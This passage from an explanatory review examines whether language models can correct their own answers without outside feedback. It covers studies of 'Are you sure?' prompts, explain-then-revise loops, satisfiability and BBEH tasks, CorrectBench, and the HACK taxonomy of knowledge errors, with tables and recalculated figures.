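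The labels alone could explain most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options. Suppose a model is told only that its answer is wrong and then picks at random from the options it has not yet tried. It would fix a quarter of its mistakes in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, or half in total. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

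Without labels, the model had to determine whether to keep an answer. GPT-3.5 did sometimes correct real mistakes. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't come. The bags are $2 each, and the question is how much they cost in total for 16 invitations. The model applied the reduction twice, first cutting the number of guests by a quarter and then multiplying by 0.75, and got $18. On review, it corrected its reading of the 0.75 and gave the right answer, $24. Over the whole GSM8K set, however, it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

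The sharp drop in accuracy on CommonsenseQA was probably due more to the prompt, which told the model to find problems with its answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so a model told to find a fault can easily switch to one of them.

They also tried more balanced prompts. The one closest to the loop's explain step was "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." After one round with this prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy went from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 81.5% on CommonsenseQA. Llama 2 70B fell from 62% to 58% on GSM8K and from 64% to 24% on CommonsenseQA. Each test used 200 questions, so GPT-4 Turbo got one fewer right on GSM8K and five fewer on CommonsenseQA. For that model, the results are better evidence that revision didn't help than that it did harm.

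### Weak first prompts and unequal budgets

A second answer can also seem better than the first because the first prompt was unclear. One of Self-Refine's largest gains was on a task that required writing text with 20 to 30 given concepts. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt did not clearly require all of them, while the feedback prompt included an instruction to look for missing ones. When they repeated the experiment with the original prompts, revision raised concept coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full instruction in the first prompt, the first attempt reached 81.8%, and revision lowered it to 75.1%.

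Revision uses extra calls to the model, so it should also be compared with other methods that use the same number of calls. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, a debate among three copies of a ChatGPT model raised accuracy from 76.7% for a single answer to 83.2% with six responses in total and 83.0% with nine. A simple majority vote over the same number of independent answers did better, reaching 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine.

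In their 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found similar faults across the field. They classed RCI and Reflexion as unrealistic because both used correct answers that a user would not have. They classed Self-Refine as unfair because some of its first prompts contained poor instructions or examples with the wrong target labels. Studies of removing harmful content had a milder version of the same fault, since their first prompts often did not ask for a harmless response.

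Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown a prompted model correcting its own best first answers on general tasks, except where answers are unusually easy to check. They argue that models can usually improve an answer when given reliable feedback but struggle to produce that feedback themselves. The explanation is therefore the weak step in explain-then-revise prompting, because it is where the model has to produce its own feedback.

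The most direct contrary evidence comes from *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, which reported gains with neutral wording and no random sampling. GPT-4 Turbo's losses also occurred without random sampling, but the prompts asked whether the answer was "correct" or "incorrect", and the paper warns that even a balanced use of those words can influence a model. The paper also compares self-correction to other prompting techniques, which suggests that the gain may come more from a better prompt than from an ability to find mistakes.

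### Answers that change back and forth

Two studies from December 2024 tested very short requests to reconsider, and accuracy fell in most cases. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions, then said, "Are you sure? Think and answer again." They used no random sampling and sent the request whether the first answer was right or wrong.

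| Model | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13% | 37% |
| o1-mini | 78.3% | 74.1% | 16% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 59% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.4% | 50.1% | 58% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 52.8% | 27% | 20% |

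Zhang and colleagues did not report the last column, which is estimated from the other three. GPT-4o was more than twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so it had some ability to detect its mistakes. Its accuracy still fell, because it started with over five right answers for every wrong one. It changed 11% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the break-even point was about 5%. The two Llama 3 models changed most of their answers, whether right or wrong, and their second answers were about as accurate as coin flips.

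Many answers also changed more than once. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the request for ten rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions.

To look for an explanation, the researchers also translated the Llama models' internal state at each layer into scores for the possible answers. In Llama 3 8B, the seemingly neutral "Are you sure?" affected these scores in much the same way as "You are wrong." In a separate analysis, when a model abandoned a right answer, the request to reconsider tended to influence the new answer more than the original question did. This fits with another result: repeating the question after the request reduced GPT-4o's loss from 4.9 points to 0.5, though it did not produce a gain.

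The models did no better on longer tasks that included a written review of the first attempt. On 100 HotpotQA questions, o1-mini's accuracy did not change and GPT-4o's fell by 2 points. On programming problems, the two models lost 4.3 and 6.8 points. The largest loss was in a text-based household simulation, where GPT-4o's success rate fell from 35.1% to 14.2%. In one task, a model had to find two pillows and put them on a sofa. It succeeded on the first attempt by moving one pillow at a time, but failed on the second because it tried to save effort by picking up both at once, which the simulation doesn't allow.

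*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* had three models answer directly, then asked them to "think again carefully". It used 187 questions about cause and effect and 250 about whether a logical argument was valid.

| Model | Causal judgment: accuracy | Logical arguments: accuracy | Logical arguments: right answers changed | Logical arguments: wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
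| GPT-4o | 67% → 66% | 62% → 66% | 12% | 30% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70% → 60% | 66% → 45% | 83% | 98% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 68% → 45% | 68% → 33% | 98% | 99% |

Every question had two possible answers, so a model that always switched would turn an accuracy of 68% into 32%. Mistral did almost exactly this on the logical arguments. GPT-4 Turbo's results also show why a user should not challenge only the answers they know to be wrong. The model would correct 98% of those, but it would also abandon 83% of its right answers if challenged in the same way.

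GPT-4o's gain of 4 points on the logical arguments is the only improvement in the table. It amounts to about 10 questions, so it could be due to chance.

### Asking for confidence between the answers

The same experiment included a version closer to the loop, in which the models rated their confidence between the two answers. In that version, the researchers also explained in the request to reconsider that they always ask for a double check. On the causal questions, Mistral changed 87% of its answers after the plain request, 71% with the explanation alone, and only 1% with both the explanation and the confidence question. GPT-4 Turbo changed 61%, 50% and 33%, respectively.

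Asking a model how confident it is may therefore protect right answers simply by making the model stick to whatever it has just endorsed, which would protect wrong answers too. In a loop that asks for confidence after the first prediction, the question can then affect the second answer as well as measure confidence in the first. A user can avoid this effect by asking the question in a separate copy of the conversation.

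The models rated their second answers too, so it is possible to estimate how many overconfident errors there were before and after. Counting wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95, GPT-4o went from about 8% of all its answers to 16%, although its accuracy stayed at 67%. GPT-4 Turbo went from 22% to 27%, and its accuracy fell from 71% to 65%. Mistral went from 25% to 22%, with no change in accuracy. (One published figure for Mistral does not fit the rest, so its second estimate relies on its overall accuracy instead.)

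These samples are small, and the models wrote no explanation between the two answers because they had been told to be brief. Still, GPT-4o made as many errors in the second round as in the first, and twice as many of them were overconfident.

### Models and people revise the same answers

Most studies of revision have no human comparison, so it is hard to know how much improvement to expect on a given task. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao and colleagues gave people and models the same two-pass task. In the first pass, they answered a question and added a comment of one or two sentences. In the second, they saw the question again with an earlier answer and comment, and decided whether to keep or change the answer. The earlier answer could be their own, one from another annotator of the same kind, or one from the other kind, so that people saw a model's answer and models saw a person's.

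There were three tasks. IMDb-Rating has 908 film reviews, and the annotator must infer each one's rating from 1 to 10. MalAlgoQA has 709 math questions with four possible rationales. TISER has 250 questions about the order and timing of events. The five main models were from 2024 and early 2025, and the human annotators were not experts.

The first column below gives the mean squared error (the average squared gap between the guessed and true ratings), so lower is better. The other two columns give accuracy.

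| | IMDb-Rating: error | MalAlgoQA: accuracy | TISER: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

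People improved on all three tasks. The models got worse at rating films and stayed about the same on the other two. People changed their answers less often than the models, but a larger share of their changes were improvements.

Tao and colleagues then compared revision with answering again without seeing the first answer, ten times for each model and task. Revision was significantly worse for all five models on the film ratings. On MalAlgoQA, accuracy was similar for every model except Claude, which scored 2 points lower with revision.

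They write that revision produced no significant gain anywhere, but their results contain one. Claude averaged 54.8% on TISER with revision and 53.0% without it (p = 0.002), a difference of four or five questions out of 250. All ten runs used the same questions, so the significance test accounts for random variation in Claude's answers but not for the choice of questions.

Two newer models also scored slightly lower on MalAlgoQA after revising their answers. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. Further rounds of revision did not help. In tests of up to five passes with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, almost all of the change came in the first revision.

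### Why spotting errors did not raise accuracy

Accuracy barely changed on MalAlgoQA, even though the models seemed good at detecting mistakes. They revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones.

Part of the reason is that both models started with more right answers than wrong ones. Mistral Large had three right answers for every wrong one. If a third of its revisions of wrong answers produced the right answer, it would have to revise wrong answers nine times as often as right ones to keep its accuracy from falling. DeepSeek-R1 started with 18 right answers for every wrong one, so at the same success rate it would have to revise wrong answers about 55 times as often as right ones.

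The models also often failed to find the right answer even when told their first answer was wrong. Tao and colleagues tested this by telling each model whether its answer was correct, without revealing the right one. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected when told they were wrong |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% |
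| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |

Only Claude and DeepSeek-R1 did better than guessing. Llama and Mistral did about half as well, so they often kept the wrong answer or chose another wrong one. However, the one-third benchmark for guessing is demanding because these questions had already misled the model, and whatever made one wrong option attractive may also have made the right one look unlikely.

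All five models still did 1.1 to 7.4 points better with this feedback than when they revised without it. Much of the benefit came from telling the models which answers were right, since they then kept 97% to 99.9% of those answers.

On the film ratings, the models revised wrong answers only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones. Their revised ratings tended to move towards the rating each model would normally give. This made other models' ratings worse but improved many of the human ones, which had been less accurate to begin with. For almost every kind of first answer, people's revisions either improved accuracy or left it unchanged, even when the answers came from models that had done better than the people.

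### How far the comparison applies to the loop

In their second prompt, Tao and colleagues told the model that the earlier answer came from "another annotator", even when it was the model's own, and instructed it to agree or disagree. In an ordinary loop, where the first prediction appears as the model's own message, the model would probably change fewer answers, both right and wrong.

The instruction to agree or disagree may also have encouraged changes. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise a film rating only if they could identify a specific error, the models made far fewer revisions and the harm shrank, though some remained. The prompt therefore caused part of the losses in the film-rating column.

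MalAlgoQA also differs from ordinary question answering in that the annotator receives a math question and a selected answer, which may be wrong, and has to choose the rationale that best matches that answer. A model that is good at solving the problem could still be bad at working out how someone else got it wrong. The results provide little evidence about whether a second pass helps a model find its own mistake in a calculation.

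The comments were also short. A loop that goes through its notes one at a time gives the model more text before the second prediction. That text might include a fact that a two-sentence comment would miss, or it might further justify a mistake.

### Can a model learn anything from its own text?

Tao and colleagues explain their results with an argument from information theory. They define the information gained from a revision as

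*I*(*y*\*; *y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁)

where *y*\* is the right answer, *x* is the question, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the first and second predictions. This quantity is called conditional mutual information. It measures how much *y*₂ reduces the uncertainty about *y*\* for someone who already knows *x* and *y*₁.

The model produces *y*₂ from the question, the first prediction, its trained weights and some random draws, none of which adds new information about the right answer. Someone who knew the question, the first prediction and the weights, and could work out everything that follows from them, would learn nothing more about the right answer from *y*₂, so the gain is zero. Adding an explanation doesn't change this, because the model writes it from the same material.

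This is an application of the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. If *t*(*X*) is anything computed from data *X*, then

*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

In words, processing data cannot increase the information it contains about something else.

The mathematics is sound, but it does not rule out a more accurate second answer. The same argument applies to the first answer, which the model also produces from the question and its weights. By this measure, *y*₁ adds no information either, whether the model answers 50% of questions correctly or 95%. The question "Is 9677 prime?" already determines its answer, so an ideal reasoner would have no uncertainty to reduce.

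Tao and colleagues estimated how often each model gave the right answer over ten runs and measured the change in the logarithm of that share. If a model is right in five runs out of ten before revision and eight afterwards, the gain is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. Unlike conditional mutual information, this number can be negative, as it was for film ratings. They acknowledge that their measure restates accuracy in other units. A proof that the conditional mutual information is zero therefore gives no reason to expect that the gain in accuracy will be zero.

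The human results also suggest that a second answer can be better without new information. People who reread a question and their own answer learn nothing from outside, yet their answers improved. This evidence would be stronger if the main results separated people's revisions of their own answers from their revisions of other people's answers, which do give them new information.

### Information that a limited reasoner can use

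A better theory has to take into account how much computation the reasoner can do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction methods that a reasoner is able to use. The uncertainty about *Y* given *X*, written *H*_𝒱(*Y* | *X*), is the lowest average error that any method in 𝒱 can achieve, where the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. The usable information in *X* is the amount by which seeing *X* lowers that error:

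*I*_𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_𝒱(*Y*) − *H*_𝒱(*Y* | *X*)

Processing can increase this measure if 𝒱 is limited, but not if 𝒱 contains every possible method, in which case it is the ordinary measure of information. Their example is an encrypted message. In principle, the encrypted text contains as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. But for a reader who can't break the code, decoding the text raises the amount of usable information from almost none to a great deal.

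Suppose a model is asked whether a number is prime, when half the possible numbers are, and can do no better than chance if it must answer in one word. Its uncertainty is then 1 bit whether or not it sees the number. If it instead writes out the trial divisions first, and then answers with 98% confidence and 98% accuracy, its uncertainty falls to about 0.14 bits. All the information in the divisions was already in the number, but writing them out lets the model use about 0.86 bits of it.

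This explains how a second pass can help, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In Xu and colleagues' theory, extra text never does harm, because the reasoner can always choose a method that ignores it. A language model processes all its explanations with the same fixed weights and won't necessarily ignore a misleading one, which can make the second answer worse than the first.

### Better answers without outside help

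Experiments also provide evidence that a model can improve on its usual answer without outside information. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that a model cannot create information it doesn't have, but argue that it may have knowledge that is hard to reach by generating text normally, and that judging a response can be easier than producing it.

Part of the difficulty comes from writing one token at a time. In greedy decoding, a model always picks the most probable next token. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete response has probability 0.30. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that complete response has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with A and therefore misses the most probable response.

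Huang, Block and colleagues sampled up to 50 responses to each question and selected the one to which the model assigned the highest total probability, using no other information to choose. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than greedy decoding.

That result weakens one explanation for the failures of revision. Huang, Chen and colleagues suggested that a well-trained model with a good prompt should give its best response the first time, so a further prompt can only distract it. If the model's usual response is often not its best, there is room for improvement. But selecting from 50 independent responses differs from rewriting one, because an early mistake in one sample does not affect the rest.

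### What a short first answer leaves unused

How much the second answer can improve on the first depends on how much reasoning went into the first. In the explain-then-revise loop, the model's first prediction is a single line, so when it later explains that prediction, it may do reasoning it had skipped. Any improvement would be real, but the model might have achieved it by reasoning before it first answered.

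*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* allows a partial comparison between reasoning before answering and reconsidering afterward. In one condition, the models planned and followed a structured line of reasoning before their first answer. On the logical arguments, this raised GPT-4 Turbo's first-answer accuracy from 66% to 74%, but asking it to think again then lowered accuracy to 57%. On the causal questions, its accuracy rose from 71% after structured reasoning to 76% after reconsidering. The second pass may have helped there, but the difference is about nine questions, which is too few to be sure.

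A fair test of explain-then-revise prompting would compare the model's second answer with both its first answer and one it reached after the same amount of reasoning without the revision step. If revision helps by making information the model already has more usable, the second answer should be best on problems where checking an answer is easier than finding one, such as some logic puzzles, and worst where the model lacks a fact it needs, since more computation won't supply it.

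## Which errors can a second pass correct?

A second pass works best when checking an answer is easier than finding one, as in a logic puzzle with explicit rules. It can also recover some facts that the model has learned but failed to use the first time. It seldom corrects errors caused by missing knowledge. Prompts to reflect also work poorly on errors that a model makes with high certainty, even when it has learned the right answer.

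### When checking is easier than solving

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* compared several kinds of task and found some of the clearest gains from revision without outside help. It tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and "Gemini Pro". The "Gemini Pro" results come from two models, because Google retired Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the study and the researchers finished with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

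For logic formulas and word games, the model answered, then reviewed and revised its answer in a single reply. For the other questions, it answered, wrote a critique, and answered again with the critique in its context. This three-step procedure is close to the explain-then-revise loop, but without the notes.

The formulas were Boolean satisfiability problems. Each one contains variables that can be true or false, and the task is to choose values that make the whole formula true. Here is a very small one:

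(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

Each bracket is a clause, and at least one item in every clause has to be true. Setting all three variables to true fails because nothing in the last clause is true. Setting A and C to true and B to false works. Three variables allow only eight combinations, but an example from the study has 19 variables and 40 clauses, which allows 524,288. Checking a proposed solution still only requires looking at each of the 40 clauses once, and a clause that fails shows which variables to reconsider.

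The table gives accuracy before and after revision. BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) is a collection of 23 kinds of difficult reasoning problem.

| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, short answers | BBEH, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
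| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

The researchers report that revision removed about 66% of the errors on satisfiability, averaged over the models. (The models' accuracies imply 68.5% if each model counts equally and 57% if each error does.) Across all five models, the percentages imply that revision corrected 212 of 359 wrong solutions and spoiled only 7 of 811 right ones.

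A second attempt combined with a reliable check may largely explain these results. If a model solved each formula again from scratch, with probability *a* of being right each time, and could always tell which of its two solutions worked, it would end up right with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)². This gives 84.5% for Flash Lite, which reached 82.9%. The same calculation gives 94.1% for Haiku and 95.4% for DeepSeek, also close to their results, but only 57.3% for Mistral, which did better. The calculation is approximate because real attempts are not independent, since some formulas are harder than others. Without the check, a second attempt would on average be no better than the first.

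The difference between the prompts may account for part of the gain. The second prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one, while the first told it only to analyze the formula and satisfy every clause. Including the checking instruction in the first prompt might have prevented some of the errors.

### Problems that need more reasoning

The gains on BBEH were smaller, and on its multiple-choice questions two of the five models lost a little accuracy. To find out which problems benefited, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each of the 23 kinds of problem for how much reasoning it needs and how easy an answer is to check. The Spearman correlation with the average gain was 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 means two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

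| Kind of problem | Reasoning rating | Checking rating | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (matching people and attributes from clues) | 97 | 36 | +16.2 |
| Web of lies (working out who is telling the truth) | 89 | 62 | +13.4 |
| Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 66 | 83 | +3.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 90 | 32 | −2.1 |
| Movie recommendation | 12 | 8 | −4.3 |

As the table shows, neither rating reliably predicts the gain. Scores rose only 3 points on the problems that were easiest to check, and they fell on geometric shapes despite those problems needing a lot of reasoning. For individual models, only about half of the correlations were statistically significant.

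The prompts may also explain the link with reasoning. The first BBEH prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine" or a multiple-choice equivalent, while the last one allowed it to think step by step. If this made the models reason less before their first answers, a second pass would help most on the problems that need the most reasoning. The loop's one-line first prediction could have the same effect.

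Revision had mixed effects on the word games, where there is often no single right move. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick out certain words. Haiku replaced its clue in 98.7% of cases, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, Flash Lite's score rose from 0.088 to 0.275. Flash Lite's reported average improvement over all the tasks was 47%, but it would be about 20% without Wordle.

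The study shows that models can correct many errors on checkable problems, but it does not show how many of those errors were overconfident, because it did not measure confidence.

### Gains that guessing could explain

The researchers also used 200 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark that *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced. The full set has 2,500 expert-level questions, and models had low accuracy and poor calibration on it at its release. All five models scored higher after revision:

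| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 19 | 12 | 18 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 17 | 22 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27 | 17 | 30 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 33 | 17 | 31 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 15 | 17 | 57 |

These counts come from the published percentages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's percentages fit a total of 161 questions, not 200, probably because the researchers left out questions on which a model failed to respond.

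The multiple-choice questions in this benchmark have five or more options. If all 200 had exactly five, random guessing would get about 40 right. The first four models began with between 19 and 33 correct answers, so replacing all their answers with random guesses would, on average, have raised their scores. Guessing alone could match the final scores of Mistral, Haiku and DeepSeek. Flash Lite's 47 is a little higher, but random guessing would score that well fairly often. With more options per question, guessing would get fewer right and explain less of the improvement. The researchers do not give the average number of options.

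The models were probably not choosing at random, but they showed little ability to recognize their right answers. The first four lost 52% to 77% of them, compared with at most 6% on satisfiability. The critique prompt may have contributed, because it told the model to identify flaws and, unlike the BBEH prompt, did not let it report that there were none. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model that started well above chance, gained just two answers.

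Unlike Tao and colleagues, the researchers did not compare revision with answering again without seeing the first answer. That comparison matters less for satisfiability problems, because guessing could not produce such large gains while changing almost no right answers.

Questions with exact answers would also make lucky guesses rarer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, left out the benchmark's multiple-choice questions for this reason. It also found that 16 of the 99 reference answers it examined closely were incorrect or physically impossible. If the reference answers to the multiple-choice questions have similar faults, some answers that revision appeared to make worse may have improved.

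### Are stronger models' errors harder to correct?

A second pass may help some models more than others, even on the same set of problems. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) argues that stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. Li tested models on 500 of the more complex math problems in GSM8K. When a model got one wrong, Li asked it to check its solution and fix any errors.

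| Model | First accuracy | Errors | Corrected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6% to 35% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 20% to 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 22% to 37% |

DeepSeek's interval is wide and overlaps both of the others. With three more corrections, it would have matched GPT-3.5's rate, and there would be no paradox to explain. The difference is much clearer after up to three rounds of checking and solving again. DeepSeek then corrected 20% of its errors, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Claude, and its interval no longer overlaps theirs.

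Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. A weak model may make an arithmetic mistake, which is easy to notice when rechecking, while a strong model is more likely to have misunderstood the problem. Li classed 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation errors, but only 22% of DeepSeek's.

These classifications are weak evidence because each model labeled its own errors. DeepSeek's percentages (44%, 33% and 22%) also cannot come from 30 errors. They would fit a total of 9, 18 or 27, so some errors must be missing. There are other discrepancies, such as Claude's initial accuracy, which is 73.3% in the text and 70.4% in the results.

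The three models also failed on different problems. DeepSeek solved 470 of the 500 problems, so the 30 it failed were probably harder than most of those GPT-3.5 got wrong. Comparing the models on problems that all three failed would show whether the stronger model is worse at correcting itself. Mistakes in the reference answers would also affect DeepSeek most. If 1% of the 500 reference answers were wrong, they could account for 5 of DeepSeek's 30 apparent errors, and a second pass should not change those 5 answers.

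In other results, stronger models do not consistently correct a smaller share of their errors. On BBEH's short-answer questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview corrected only 9% of its errors, compared with 14% to 24% for the weaker models. But it corrected 25% on the multiple-choice questions, a higher share than three of the other four models, and all seven of its errors on satisfiability. In the experiment that compared people's revisions with models', DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate model on the math rationales and corrected the largest share of its errors when told they were wrong.

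In Li's experiment, Claude recognized only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong when asked directly, yet it corrected 29% of them. A model can therefore fix an error by solving the problem again, even if it would not have identified the error in a critique. GPT-3.5 recognized 82% of its wrong solutions, but Li did not ask the models to judge correct ones, so GPT-3.5 may have tended to call solutions wrong whether or not they were.

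Li also asked each model which step was wrong, then gave the model's reply back to it as a hint. The hints lowered the correction rate from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude. Li writes that they hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected eight errors with hints and five without. If a model's explanation identifies the wrong step, the model may focus on the wrong part of the problem in its second prediction.

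### Models that already reason at length

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares more methods and models. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, uses about 100 questions from each of several existing sets. The table gives average accuracy over several models for an ordinary first prompt, chain of thought, and four revision methods that use no outside tools. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and MATH contains competition problems.

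| Method | HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 80.8% | 80.0% | 18.6% | 86.5% | 75.1% |
| Chain of thought | 83.3% | 78.0% | 16.5% | 92.0% | 72.6% |
| RCI | 79.7% | 76.3% | 20.0% | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 83.0% | 78.5% | 37.4% | 92.2% | 79.3% |
| Self-Refine | 85.5% | 81.1% | 40.7% | 91.7% | 81.8% |
| Reflexion without tools | 69.5% | 63.9% | 19.3% | 67.6% | 65.0% |

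Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction helps most on complex tasks, but the 22-point gain from Self-Refine on GPQA may overstate the benefit. The first prompt scored 18.6%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions. Something other than a lack of knowledge may have lowered that score, such as answers in a format that the scoring did not recognize. If the second prompt fixed the format, it would appear to have corrected errors. The gains of 4 to 7 points on MATH from Chain-of-Verification and Self-Refine are smaller but more credible. On GSM8K, chain of thought did about as well as the best revision methods, so revision may have helped there only by adding reasoning.

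In many cases, the method mattered more than the task. Reflexion, which is designed to use outside feedback, lost 10 to 19 points on four of the five sets without it. RCI's scores changed little.

Tie and colleagues also report that models trained to reason gain little from further correction. Their main evidence is DeepSeek-V3, which stayed close to its first scores on most tasks. They count it as a reasoning model because its developers trained it partly on the checking patterns of DeepSeek-R1. But QwQ-32B, another model in the same group, improved considerably on most question sets, so the general claim depends heavily on DeepSeek-V3.

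Still, a second pass will probably help less when the model reasons at length before its first answer. The model may already have checked its work and corrected the errors that a review would catch. It also starts with more correct answers that a revision could make wrong. The small gains for the Gemini Pro models fit this explanation, but they do not show whether checking during the first answer is why the gains were small.

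### Errors on facts the model knows

On factual questions, there may be nothing to calculate or check, so correction depends on whether the model has the right fact. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sort errors by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
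| Lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Both types of error in the middle column, where certainty is high, are overconfident. The explain-then-revise loop may correct certainty misalignment because the model contains the right answer, but it has no such answer to draw on when the error is an uninformed guess.

To test whether a model had the knowledge to answer a question, Simhi and colleagues asked the question six times, once without random sampling and five times with it. They classed the model as having the knowledge if all six answers were right and as lacking it if none were. Three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, gave six right answers for about two thirds of the questions in the TriviaQA dataset, but for only about a third of those in Natural Questions. Fewer than 6% of questions got a mix of right and wrong answers.

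The researchers then added harmless wording to the questions that a model had answered consistently. Some prompts asked for help with a tricky question, and others asked the model to be accurate. The models now got 4% to 6% of these questions wrong on TriviaQA and 7% to 14% on Natural Questions. Llama, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

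Simhi and colleagues checked their classification by pushing the models' internal activity towards patterns typical of right answers. This adds no facts, so it should mainly correct errors when the model already knows the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of other errors. The difference supports the classification, though most errors of both kinds remained.

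Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. The researchers measured certainty by token probability, by the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and by agreement in meaning across samples. They set the threshold where it best separated errors from right answers, so the probability that counts as "high" varies by model. Certainty was less informative after a model had been trained to follow instructions. About 20% of the original Mistral model's errors had a token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

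The 43% is easy to misread because it is a share of a small group. Mistral knew 31% of the answers on Natural Questions, and everyday wording led it to miss about 9% of those, or 3% of all the questions. At most about 42% of these errors, or roughly 1 question in 100, were highly certain. Mistral never gave the right answer to 64% of the questions, so most of its errors on this set came from facts it could not produce at all. The balance may differ for larger models, which know more.

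These high-certainty errors are uncommon but persistent. They were several times as likely to recur under a different prompt as randomly chosen errors on known facts. Simhi and colleagues also tested ways of catching or avoiding them, including a prompt that asks the model to reflect on its answer. Prompt-based methods did worst, and methods that use the model's certainty did better. The most successful method used a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, but ordinary users cannot train one.

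This is discouraging for the loop because its explanation step also prompts the model to reflect. However, the experiment did not include the notes or a detailed explanation, and it mostly tested whether a method could avoid the wrong answer, for example by abstaining. Writing down related facts might bring out the right answer when a plain request to reflect does not.

### Errors that another wording corrects

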